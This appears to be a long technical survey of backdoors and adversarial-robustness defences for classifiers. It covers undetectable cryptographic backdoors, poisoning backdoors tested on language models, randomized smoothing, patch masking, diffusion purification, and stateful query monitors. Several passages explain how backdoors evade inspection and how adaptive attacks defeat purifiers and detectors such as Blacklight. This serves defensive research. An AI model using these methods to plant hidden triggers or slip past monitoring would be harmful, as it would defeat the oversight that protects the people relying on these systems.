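These results all assume an honest trainer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that orders a classifier from a dishonest supplier. The supplier keeps a secret key that lets it change the classification of any input by altering the input very slightly. The paper gives two ways to build such a backdoor, each hidden from a different kind of inspector.

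The first adds a digital signature check to any classifier. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The tampered network treats part of its input, such as the most significant bits of every pixel, as a message and the remaining bits as a possible signature. The network changes its answer if the signature is valid and otherwise behaves exactly like the original. To activate the backdoor, the supplier signs the message and writes the signature into the least significant bits, where nobody would see it.

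If one-way functions exist, which nearly all of cryptography assumes, no efficient test can find a single input on which the tampered and original networks differ. Even someone who has seen many activated inputs can't make a new one. But an inspector who reads the network's weights might notice the signature check, because this construction doesn't disguise it.

The second construction withstands that inspection too, but it covers only certain simple networks. One of them has a single hidden layer with random weights $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$, and training sets only the output weights $w_i$:

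$$h(x) = \text{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The supplier trains the model honestly on the client's data but draws the $g_i$ from a rigged distribution. Adding the secret key to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a period. Since $\cos(\theta+\pi) = -\cos\theta$, every term changes sign, which flips the classification. Telling the rigged weights from random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. However, the key is the same for every input, so anyone who obtains an input both with and without it can subtract one from the other to recover the key and use the backdoor too.

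This undermines robustness tests on a delivered model. Suppose some training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, and a supplier could backdoor that method in this way. Every input to the tampered classifier would have an adversarial example, but no efficient test could distinguish the tampered classifier from the robust one. Any efficient procedure that certified the robust classifier would therefore also certify the tampered one, so no such procedure could be reliable. The paper leaves open whether the second construction extends to deep networks trained from start to finish.

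If engineers compute a guard's class means, activation boxes or thresholds from a model with the second kind of backdoor, no efficient test can distinguish the results from those of an honestly trained model, and the guard will show no sign of trouble on normal images. However, the proofs apply to inspectors who have no inputs that activate the backdoor, and a runtime guard does receive such inputs. It might detect unusual activations, but this is not guaranteed. A second classifier from an independent supplier is more likely to work, because the first supplier's key has no special effect on it, whereas a guard from the same supplier could have its own backdoor.

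Other remedies help only partly. Further training may not remove the backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build any network so that gradient descent leaves the network unchanged. A supplier could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training program, but the proof must also cover the random numbers the program used, because the second construction tampers only with those.

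The guard can also add random noise to copies of the input and average the model's answers. Small changes to the input then barely affect the averaged answer, whatever the supplier has hidden in the model. This works if the guard's designers know how large a change the backdoor uses. More noise protects against larger changes but makes the answers less accurate. A supplier who knows the noise level can design the backdoor around a larger change and use error-correcting codes so that the signature survives the noise.

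An attacker who can only slip mislabelled examples into the training set has much less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such an attacker can't hide the trigger rule behind cryptography. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and let $S$ be the attacker's poisoned sample. If training on $S$ installs the backdoor, then training has learned $V$ from examples. A defender with an equally large sample of inputs, correctly marked as triggered or not, can run the same training and use the resulting model to recognise triggers:

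$$h_S(x) = B\big(\text{Train}(S), x\big), \qquad \Pr\big[h_S(x)\neq V(x)\big] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$$

$B$ indicates whether the backdoor fires, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are its error rates on inputs with and without the trigger. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker and defender both succeeded. When the rule was based on a problem from lattice cryptography, neither did better than chance.

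The proof assumes that the defender knows the training procedure, has full access to the model and can get enough labelled examples of triggered inputs. If a few hundred stop signs with yellow squares were enough to plant a backdoor, a few hundred labelled examples would also be enough to train a guard against it. In practice, defenders get these examples from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after an incident, so they may not be able to train the guard until the model has already misread a stop sign.

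## Certified radii and input purification

Running a model on noisy copies of an input and combining the answers limits the effect of backdoors and of any small perturbation, without having to detect the attack first. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how much an input can change while the combined answer stays the same.

### Voting under noise

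Randomised smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$. For an input $x$, $g$ returns the class that $f$ chooses most often when random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every pixel value:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose the top class has a probability of at least $p_A$, which is more than one half. Then $g$ returns the same class for every altered input $x+\delta$ whose change has an $\ell_2$ length below

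$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

This $R$ is the certified radius. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ because 90% of a bell curve lies to the left of the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With $\sigma = 0.5$, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is about 0.64. On a 32-by-32 colour image, this covers a change of just under 3/255 to every colour value, but not a change of 8/255, which has a length of 1.74.

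The proof is based on the classifier that would lose the most votes. An attacker who adds $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and all we know about $f$ is that it assigns at least 90% of the original cloud to the top class. The worst possible $f$ has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and the cloud moves towards the side assigned to another class. The top class then keeps a share of $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$. In the example, a change of length 0.5 lowers this share from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Because $f$ could be this classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

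Cohen and colleagues estimate $p_A$ because it can't be computed exactly for a deep network. They classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then classify 100,000 new copies and count the votes for that class. From the count they compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. About 90,300 votes out of 100,000 give a bound of 0.90. With only 100 copies and 90 votes, the bound would be about 0.77 and the radius 0.37.

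Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on a consumer graphics card of the time. Predicting a class without a radius took only 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies, but the procedure then abstained on 12% of images. The number of copies limits the radius that can be certified. A radius of 1.74 with $\sigma = 0.5$ would require $p_A$ to be about 0.99975, and proving that would take about 27,000 copies even if every vote went to the same class.

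The 0.1% chance of error applies to each certificate, so a car that certified ten frames a second could issue up to 36 faulty certificates an hour. A faulty certificate overstates the radius, but the label may still be right. Reducing the chance of error to one in a million only lowers the radius in the example from 0.641 to 0.637.

The choice of noise level matters more. Stronger noise allows larger radii but hides detail that the classifier needs. Cohen and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers at several noise levels and, for each radius, reported the one with the best certified accuracy, meaning the share of images that it classified correctly with at least that radius:

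| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack | Best $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.0 |

These radii are small for images of this size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a radius of 1.0 only covers changing every value by two thirds of a brightness step, on a scale of 255 steps. Covering a change of 8/255 to every value would require a radius of 12.2.

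An ordinary classifier does badly in such a vote because it has never seen heavily noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them. Denoised smoothing, which Hadi Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids the retraining by putting a denoising network in front of a ready-made classifier. The proof assumes nothing about $f$, so the denoiser and the classifier can together count as $f$, and the formula for the radius stays the same. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) describes how later researchers used diffusion models as the denoiser. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this approach to reach a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, without retraining either network.

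### Accepting only certified answers

A guard can compute the radius only for the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered, but that is enough. Let $x$ be the unaltered sign and $\hat x$ the image that reaches the guard. If the guard accepts an answer only when $R(\hat x) \ge r$, then

$$\|\hat x - x\|_2 < r \le R(\hat x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g(\hat x) = g(x)$$

If the attacker's change is shorter than $r$, any accepted label is guaranteed to be the one $g$ would have given the unaltered sign. The guard can check the radius but not the length of the attacker's change.

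The attacker can still cause rejections. Any change reduces the radius by at most its own length, so a sign with a radius of $2r$ or more is accepted whatever the attacker does within the budget, apart from sampling errors. A sign with a radius between $r$ and $2r$ may be rejected. With $r = 0.5$, an attacker can't change the accepted label of a sign whose radius is 0.64, but might cut its radius to 0.14 and have it rejected. The same factor of two appears in Tramèr's theorem about detectors and classifiers.

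The guard rejects many inputs even without an attacker. Based on Cohen and colleagues' figures, a threshold of 0.5 would make it reject 18 of every 67 images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly. If the guard must also keep accepting correct answers under attack, the relevant figure is the certified accuracy at radius 1.0, which was 37%.

A certified label can be wrong. If $g$ consistently misclassifies a clean 30 sign as an 80, the wrong label can have a large radius. The label "deer" on a Norwegian moose sign can also have a large radius, so a certify-or-reject guard still needs an out-of-distribution check. An attacker who exceeds the budget can also move the image so far into the wrong class that the wrong label is certified.

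A sticker can easily exceed the budget. On a 32-by-32 image, a sticker of 6 by 6 pixels that changes each colour value by 0.8 has an $\ell_2$ length of 8.3. Fog that brightens every value by 0.1 has a length of 5.5, although most people would still read the sign. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, argue that certificates also miss invisible changes longer than the radius, and that needing thousands of model calls per image is impractical.

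Small perturbations are still a realistic threat where people see the same image as the model, because they might notice a more obvious change such as a sticker. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues misled six commercial vision-language models with subtly altered images in 22% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model and the task.

### Verifying robustness at runtime

Formal verification can establish a radius without random noise. An exact method translates the network into a logic or optimisation problem and determines whether any change up to a given size alters the label. A conservative method, such as interval bound propagation, either proves that no such change exists or gives no answer. A guard can repeat the test at different sizes to narrow down the largest radius around the current input within which the label stays the same.

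According to Schotschneider and colleagues, Liu and colleagues built a monitor of this kind in 2023 for small networks that classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Adversarial images had much smaller radii than correctly classified ones, so the monitor could separate the two. This makes sense if the attacker stops as soon as the label changes, because the image is then just across a decision boundary. An attacker who knows about the monitor can move the image further from the boundary.

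If the guard requires a verified radius at least as large as the attacker's budget, no attack within that budget can get a changed label accepted, by the same argument as for certify-or-reject. But an ordinary network has adversarial examples close to nearly every normal image, so this guard would reject almost everything. A lower threshold would let the guard accept normal images, but without the guarantee. The strict version is therefore usable only if the network is already robust.

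Computing time is the other difficulty. When Cohen and colleagues reviewed the field in 2019, exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, and networks of that size needed special training that limited what they could learn. Conservative methods are faster but underestimate the radius. This is safe because it only makes the guard reject more images than necessary.

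### Masks against patches

PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang, Saeed Mahloujifar and Prateek Mittal introduced in 2021, masks parts of the image to prove that a patch can't change the label. The proof assumes there is only one patch, which can be anywhere in the image but no larger than a size set in advance.

The designers choose a set of masks such that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is. For a 5-by-5 patch on a 32-by-32 sign, 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels are enough, in six rows of six that overlap slightly. The guard then proceeds as follows:

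1. It classifies the image once with each mask. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each masked image whose answer differs from the majority and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If all the answers with two masks match that minority answer, it returns the minority answer.
3. If no minority answer passes, it returns the majority answer.

The guarantee covers every image whose clean version the classifier labels correctly under every mask and every pair of masks. With 36 masks, that makes 666 cases. If someone adds a patch to a stop sign, one of the masks hides the patch, so the classifier receives the same input as it would from the clean sign under that mask and outputs "stop". If the outputs for all 36 masks agree, they must therefore all be "stop".

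If another mask leaves the patch visible and produces a minority answer of "80", one of the masks added in the second round hides the patch and changes the answer to "stop", so "80" fails the test. If "stop" is the minority answer, the image with the patch hidden gives "stop" under every second mask and passes, so the attack fails in this case too.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had a certified accuracy of about 62% against a square patch covering 2% of the image, and an accuracy of about 84% without an attack. The certified accuracy was measured on clean, labelled images. In a car, for example, the guard has no clean copy of the road sign in view, so it can't determine whether the guarantee covers that sign.

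A guard that is allowed to reject inputs needs only the first round. It accepts only if all 36 predictions agree. One of those predictions comes from an image with the patch hidden, so the accepted label is correct whenever the classifier labels the clean sign correctly under every single mask. This requirement is weaker than being correct under every pair of masks, but an attacker can force a rejection with a patch that changes some of the predictions.

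PatchCleanser needs at least 36 model calls per image. A successor, PatchCURE, reduces the work by masking features inside the network, so only the later layers run repeatedly. The comparison by Zheng and colleagues includes two certified defences for object detectors, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. DetectorGuard raises an alarm if a patch-resistant classifier finds signs of an object where the detector reports none.

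The assumption about the size and number of patches excludes many real attacks. Two stickers far apart on a stop sign violate it, since no single mask hides both. Designers can allow for more or larger patches, but then the masks hide more of the sign and the classifier fails more often. Masking doesn't help against a poster that covers the whole sign.

### Purification with diffusion models

Purification aims to remove the perturbation before the classifier sees the image. The best-known version is DiffPure, by Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It uses a diffusion model that has learned, from normal images, how to turn noise gradually into a picture. DiffPure first adds noise to the received image $x_a$:

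$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\eta, \qquad \eta\sim N(0, I)$$

Here $t^*$ sets the noise level, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ rises from 0 to 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, adding a little new randomness at each one. Finally, an ordinary classifier labels the result.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike. Enough noise therefore obscures the perturbation, though too much also removes detail needed to classify the image. They set the amount of noise through the diffusion time $t^*$, using 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet.

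In the first tests, the classifier with DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. The best network of the same architecture adversarially trained without extra data kept 65.2%. On ImageNet, against perturbations of up to 4/255, a standard ResNet-50 network with DiffPure kept 40.9%.

DiffPure also worked against different kinds of attack. A network trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes was 49% accurate under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 19% under $\ell_2$ attacks and 5% when the attacker slightly warped the image. DiffPure was 70%, 71% and 55% accurate, respectively. Nie and colleagues warned that it was too slow for real-time use and sensitive to changes in colour.

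When they removed the randomness from the denoising steps in one of their own experiments, accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, while accuracy without an attack rose slightly. This was a sign of a possible problem, because the change should have mattered much less if purification worked mainly by cleaning the image.

### Stronger tests of purifiers

To attack a purifier properly, an attacker needs the gradient through every denoising step, but storing all the intermediate computations takes more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues used a method that saves memory but in practice only approximates the gradient. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, store only the image after each step and recompute the rest as needed. This gives the exact gradient in about twice the time, and memory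 use does not grow with the number of steps.

Athalye and colleagues' trick for rounded images treats the processed image as the original when computing the gradient. In Du and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 86% accuracy against attacks using this trick, but only 42% against attacks using the exact gradient. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the trick fails here because a diffusion purifier alters even clean images considerably. Blurring or JPEG compression changes an image only slightly, so ignoring the change does little harm.

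Randomness complicates the scoring as well. The same attacked image may lead to the right label after one purification and the wrong label after the next. *ADBM* (2024) combined full gradients with averaging over many random draws. Kassis and colleagues corrected errors in earlier gradient code and scored ten purifications of each image. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) let the attacker know the random noise in advance, and Liu and Wei report the result of that test as 16.8%. The figures for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 are:

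| Test | Method | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Approximate gradients, one purification | 70.6% |
| *ADBM* | Full gradients | 45.8% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact gradients, average over 50 purifications | 41.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact gradients, majority of 10 purifications | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact gradients, all 10 purifications must give the right label | 17.2% |
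| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | Attacker knows the noise | 16.8% |

The tests used different classifiers and versions of the purifier, and several used only 256 to 512 images, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. But every later figure is below the 53% that adversarially trained networks average on the public leaderboard. On ImageNet, Du and colleagues cut the accuracy with ResNet-50 from 41% to 22%, in a test on only 100 images.

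The relevant row depends on how the guard works. If it purifies each image once and the attacker may resubmit the same image, each attempt uses new randomness, so one failure in ten attempts is enough for the attack to succeed. A login system can block someone after ten attempts, but a spam filter can limit resubmissions only if it stores past inputs and compares new ones with them. Kassis and colleagues recommend a majority vote over several purifications, which takes several times the computation but makes attackers less likely to succeed by chance.

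One early result has held up better. Nie and colleagues reported 78.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.5, and Du and colleagues found 77.7% when averaging over 50 purifications and 70% with one purification. That is close to the average for adversarially trained networks.

Attacks not limited by these budgets reduce accuracy far more. Kassis and colleagues optimised smooth changes that affect neighbouring pixels together, because a purifier's noise hides isolated pixel changes more easily. They used a measure of perceptual similarity instead of a norm to keep the altered image looking like the original. Even with a majority vote, DiffPure kept at most 3.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. Adding an adversarially trained classifier didn't help; accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.8%.

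### Why purification protects less than it seemed to

Liu and Wei measured how far purified images were from the clean originals. On CIFAR-10, purification increased the average $\ell_2$ distance of attacked images from 1.08 to 3.64 and reduced their structural similarity to the originals. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise finds that purifiers more often weaken or redirect a perturbation than remove it.

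Most of that movement is random. The purifier's own noise affected the result about 170 times as much as differences between the inputs did. When Liu and Wei fixed the noise, the average radius of a group of slightly different inputs shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. They conclude that this compression is a real benefit of purification, and that the randomness adds an apparent benefit by keeping attackers from finding the best direction. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* attributes more of the robustness to randomness and proposes training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations to teach it to remove them.

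Kassis and colleagues emphasise a different weakness, which is that the diffusion model used for purification is itself a neural network, and an attacker who has its gradients can steer it towards an output that the classifier mislabels. This undermines the usual argument for purification, which treats the model as a fixed filter that always returns natural images.

Newer purifiers have run into the same problem. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the received image only to guide the denoising. Its reported accuracy under attack was about 92%, but that test left out the gradient through the guidance. Kassis and colleagues included that gradient and measured 26% accuracy for a majority vote and under 3% when all 128 purifications had to be classified correctly. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) likewise found in *TARO* that purifiers that optimise the image step by step can look far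 more robust than they are if the attack leaves out part of the gradient.

TARO, a purifier by Wesego and Rooshenas, repeatedly adjusts the image towards a target built from several denoised versions. With two versions, the target is $u_c + \gamma(u_f - u_c)$. The coarse version $u_c$ uses strong noise, which suppresses the perturbation, and the fine version $u_f$ uses weak noise, which preserves detail. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much detail to restore. Wesego and Rooshenas report better accuracy than earlier purifiers under $\ell_\infty$ attacks that use gradients through this procedure, but they found $\ell_2$ attacks harder to resist. As with every purifier that lacks a proof of robustness, a stronger attack could lower the reported accuracy.

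A purifier also needs to be trained on images similar to the classifier's. When Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with a diffusion model trained on an unrelated dataset, accuracy under attack fell from 35% to 8%. Accuracy without an attack fell only from 91% to 83%, so tests on unattacked images would barely have revealed the mismatch.

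## Monitoring sequences of inputs

Single-input guards, such as perturbation detectors and boxes around activations, check each image independently. A guard that keeps a record of earlier inputs can detect someone testing small variations of one image, or the model producing different outputs for nearly identical images. It can also combine alarms that are too unreliable to act on individually.

### Recognising an attack in progress

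An attacker who can't see inside a model can estimate its gradient by sending many slightly different copies of an image $x$ and comparing the answers. One common method adds random noise $u_i$ of strength $\sigma$ to $n$ copies and weights each noise pattern by the resulting loss:

$$\nabla L \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x+\sigma u_i)\,u_i$$

These attacks often take hundreds or thousands of queries, most of them nearly identical. Stateful detectors record past queries and look for near-duplicates.

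Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, describe a detector that stores a short fingerprint of every query. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, it works as follows:

1. It rounds the 3,072 colour values to levels 50 apart, on a scale of 0 to 255.
2. It slides a window of 20 values along the image and computes a hash, a number that looks random, from each of the 3,053 windows.
3. It keeps the top 50 hashes in numerical order as the fingerprint.
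4. It rejects the query if more than 25 of these hashes also appear in the fingerprint of one earlier query.

Rounding hides most tiny changes. A single value that moves to another level affects at most 20 windows and replaces an average of only a third of a hash in the fingerprint. The hashes also depend on a secret random number, so the attacker can't compute a fingerprint in advance.

In tests on digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Blacklight detected four of five attacks within 2 to 7 queries and the fifth within 19 to 48. When it rejected every query it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Its false-alarm rate on the test images was below 0.1%. Blacklight resets its store about once a day to save space, so an attacker could pause after each rejection until the next reset, but the fastest attack would then have taken about three years.

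### How attackers adapted

Each rejection gives the attacker information about what the detector considers similar. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) used this information to improve six existing attacks. Their method first adjusts the noise strength $\sigma$ until the detector accepts most queries. It then attacks with noise of that strength and replaces any query the detector still rejects. It chooses the length of each attack step in the same way. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector is in use.

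More noise helps attackers evade Blacklight because rounding hides only small changes. If colour values were independent and evenly spread, moving each one up or down by 1 would change 2% of the rounded values and leave about two thirds of Blacklight's windows intact. Moving each by 5 would leave only 12% intact. Real images have smooth areas where more windows survive, but the attackers in this test could change each value by up to about 13.

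All six standard attacks had failed completely against Blacklight. The adapted versions succeeded on 81% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images and 38% to 100% of ImageNet images. The best attack on CIFAR-10 needed about 1,540 queries on average, compared with about 900 against an unprotected model. At typical prices for online services, the detector added less than a dollar to the cost of that attack and about $18 to the cost of the most expensive attack.

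Changing Blacklight's settings didn't help much. A stricter similarity threshold raised the false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When a second stateful detector was added, the best attack succeeded 95% of the time. Feng and colleagues also considered returning random labels instead of rejections, but a random wrong label on an unaltered image would give the attacker an error without any need to perturb the image.

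### Looking for a trend in the answers

Blacklight can wrongly flag honest users who send similar pictures. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tested it on 100 sequences of successive stills from a fixed camera. It flagged all 100 with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings.

Their own detector also starts by looking for similar queries. It rounds more coarsely, to levels 80 apart, and adds randomness to the rounding so that an attacker can't predict the result. Once it has found at least 15 similar queries, it checks how the model's answers developed. It takes the class predicted for the first query and follows that class's probability through the whole group. In an attack, each query builds on earlier answers, so this probability tends to follow a trend. The detector measures the trend with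 the Ljung–Box statistic:

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^{\,2}}{n-k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of queries and $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between probabilities that are $k$ queries apart, for $k$ up to $h$. The detector flags the group if a $Q$ this large would occur less than 2.5% of the time without such correlation.

The new detector caught all 100 attack sequences on each dataset and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones, which included the camera stills. In a harder test, the team hid 50 attack queries among 7,000 harmless ones. The detector found at least 98% of the attack queries. Its average false-positive rate on ImageNet was 0.06, compared with 0.42 for Blacklight, but the paper defines this rate inconsistently. A rate of 0.06 means about 420 false alarms if it is the share of harmless queries that were flagged, or about 3 if it is the share of flagged queries that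 were harmless.

The accuracy of the trend test also depends on what honest users send. Scores from a fixed camera may fluctuate without a pattern, but as a camera moves towards a road sign, the probability of the correct class would probably rise steadily, which could trigger a false alarm.

Lee, Fang and Chang argue that an adaptive attacker would need to add so much noise to pass the similarity check that the answers would no longer be useful. In their tests, two attacks adapted with the method from 2023 never succeeded within 50,000 queries. They concede that this doesn't rule out a successful attack. With only 20 images per dataset, even a true success rate of 13% could plausibly have produced no successes. Their version of the attacks may also have been weak, since it never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had succeeded on 82% and 98% of images with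 the same two attacks. The test covered only the similarity check, so it doesn't show what happens when an attacker tries to disguise the trend in the answers.

### Attacks that leave no trail

A detector that keeps a separate record for each account is easy to evade. Feng and colleagues defeated an older detector of this kind, which bans an account after detecting an attack, by spreading ordinary attacks over 2 to 21 accounts. Blacklight avoids this by comparing queries from all accounts, but two customers who upload the same popular picture can then trigger an alarm.

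A query store doesn't help if the attacker prepares the image on a substitute model, as Zhang and colleagues did, and sends only the finished result. Li, Shan and colleagues acknowledge that Blacklight can't detect this and suggest combining it with adversarial training. That combination stopped an early substitute-model attack on CIFAR-10, but they didn't test it against newer ones. A car has the same problem because it may see a prepared sticker only once. Blacklight would also flag many of the camera images from an ordinary drive, since near-duplicates are normal among them.

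Monitoring sequences of queries requires storing data about users. Blacklight stores hashes instead of pictures, and the hashes are hard to turn back into pictures. But the operator knows the secret number used in the hashing and can check whether somebody has submitted a particular picture since the last reset. This could be a privacy problem for medical scans or photographs of people.

### Different answers to similar inputs

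Similar images are useful to a guard that checks whether the model answers them consistently. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built such a monitor, called Clemont. It stores each input $x_i$ with the model's output $z_i$ and checks whether

$$d_X(x_i,x_j)\le\epsilon \implies d_Z(z_i,z_j)\le\delta \qquad\text{for all } i,j\le n$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Z$ measure the distance between inputs and between outputs. When a new input breaks this rule, Clemont returns every earlier input that was close to it but received a different output. A person can then examine the conflicting cases, because the monitor doesn't know which answer was right.

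This property covers only the inputs that the model has received in one run. Robustness on all inputs requires the same rule to hold for every possible pair. A single alarm proves that the model isn't robust on all inputs, but a run without alarms doesn't prove that it is. If a car encounters an altered stop sign and has no similar image of the original stored, the monitor has nothing to compare it with. The monitor also raises no alarm if the model misclassifies both signs in the same way.

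The weaker property is achievable, unlike the stronger one. If small steps can turn a stop sign into an 80 sign, a classifier that distinguishes the two must change its output at some step, and the images just before and after that step break the rule. A run satisfies the rule as long as it contains no such pair.

Gupta and colleagues tested Clemont on streams that included adversarially altered images. On CIFAR-10, the violation rate was 0.95 for an ordinary network and 0.20 for one of the most robust available. (The paper labels these figures as percentages, but they make sense only as fractions.) On ImageNet, the rates were 0.77 and 0.19.

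Checking each new input takes longer as the record grows, because the monitor has to search the record for the input's neighbours. With full-size ImageNet pictures, one version took 38 seconds per image, or 0.6 seconds when it split the search among 16 processor threads. It needed at least 65 gigabytes of memory for a test of 10,000 images, which a camera taking ten frames a second would produce in 17 minutes. Clemont can instead compare short lists of features from a separate network. The search then needs much less computation, and Clemont can treat a clear and a foggy picture of the same sign as similar, but the quality of the comparison is limited by the quality of those features.

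### Adding up weak alarms

Some problems, such as a dirty lens or a change of season, affect many inputs in a row. A guard can detect such lasting drift even if it misses most individual images. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) describes a monitor small enough to run on a simple chip. The monitor tracks eight numbers, including the average brightness of the input, the largest activation in one layer and the model's top probability. It flags an input if any of them is outside the normal range for the predicted class.

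With a CIFAR-10 network, TERMon flagged 1.03% of normal images and 13.6% of pictures of house numbers, which the network had never seen. It therefore missed more than six of every seven unfamiliar images. But 100 unfamiliar images produce about 14 flags on average, and 100 normal ones produce about one. If each input is flagged independently with probability $p$, the number of flags $X$ in 100 inputs follows a binomial distribution:

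$$P(X\ge 6) = \sum_{k=6}^{100}\binom{100}{k}p^k(1-p)^{100-k}$$

This gives 0.995 for $p = 0.136$ and 0.0006 for $p = 0.0103$. The table compares this rule with a stricter one, and shows what happens if the flags aren't independent:

| Rule | Chance of an alarm, normal images | Chance of an alarm, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| One input, one flag | 1.03% | 13.6% |
| At least 6 flags in 100 | 0.06% | 99.5% |
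| At least 8 flags in 100 | 0.001% | 97.0% |
| At least 6 flags in 100, if each block of ten frames gets the same verdict | 9.8% | 77% |

At ten frames a second, a guard that checks each successive block of 100 frames would raise a false alarm about every four and a half hours with the six-flag rule and about every eleven days with the eight-flag rule. The last row shows how much these figures depend on the frames being independent. Successive frames resemble each other, so one odd-looking lorry could cause six flags. Engineers therefore need to measure false alarms on real recordings in their original order, or use frames far enough apart to be nearly independent.

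Monitoring a sequence does not help against a single crafted input. That input can add at most one flag, so if the other 99 inputs are normal, the total will almost certainly stay below six. TERMon flagged only 16.1% of successful adversarial images from a multi-step attack and 1.3% of those from a single-step attack, even though neither attack was designed to evade it.

TERMon works much better when something has damaged the model's stored weights, because the damage affects every later input. In the main test, Sateesan and Dushku flipped random bits in the weights. Ten of the 18 damaged models lost 50 to 74 percentage points of accuracy, and TERMon flagged at least 66.5% of inputs to each of those ten. With flags this frequent, a rule that raises an alarm after two flags in three inputs detects the damage within twelve inputs at least 99% of the time, again assuming independence. But normal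 images would trigger this rule in about one of every 3,200 groups of three. Requiring four flags in six inputs reduces false alarms to about one in 9.2 million inputs and still detects the damage within twelve inputs at least 93.6% of the time.

### Limiting false alarms over time

Any fixed window rule will eventually raise a false alarm if the guard runs long enough. A sequential test can limit the chance of a false alarm over the guard's whole lifetime. It starts with a score of $M_0 = 1$ and multiplies it after each input by the ratio of two probabilities, one for drift and one for normal operation. With TERMon's figures, the update is

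$$M_t = M_{t-1}\times\begin{cases}0.136/0.0103 \approx 13.2 & \text{if the input is flagged}\\ 0.864/0.9897 \approx 0.873 & \text{if it is not}\end{cases}$$

In normal operation the expected value of this factor is 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the score ever reaching 1,000 to at most 1 in 1,000, however long the guard runs. If unfamiliar images arrive from the start, the score reaches 1,000 after an average of 30 to 41 inputs, though flags on the first three inputs are enough.

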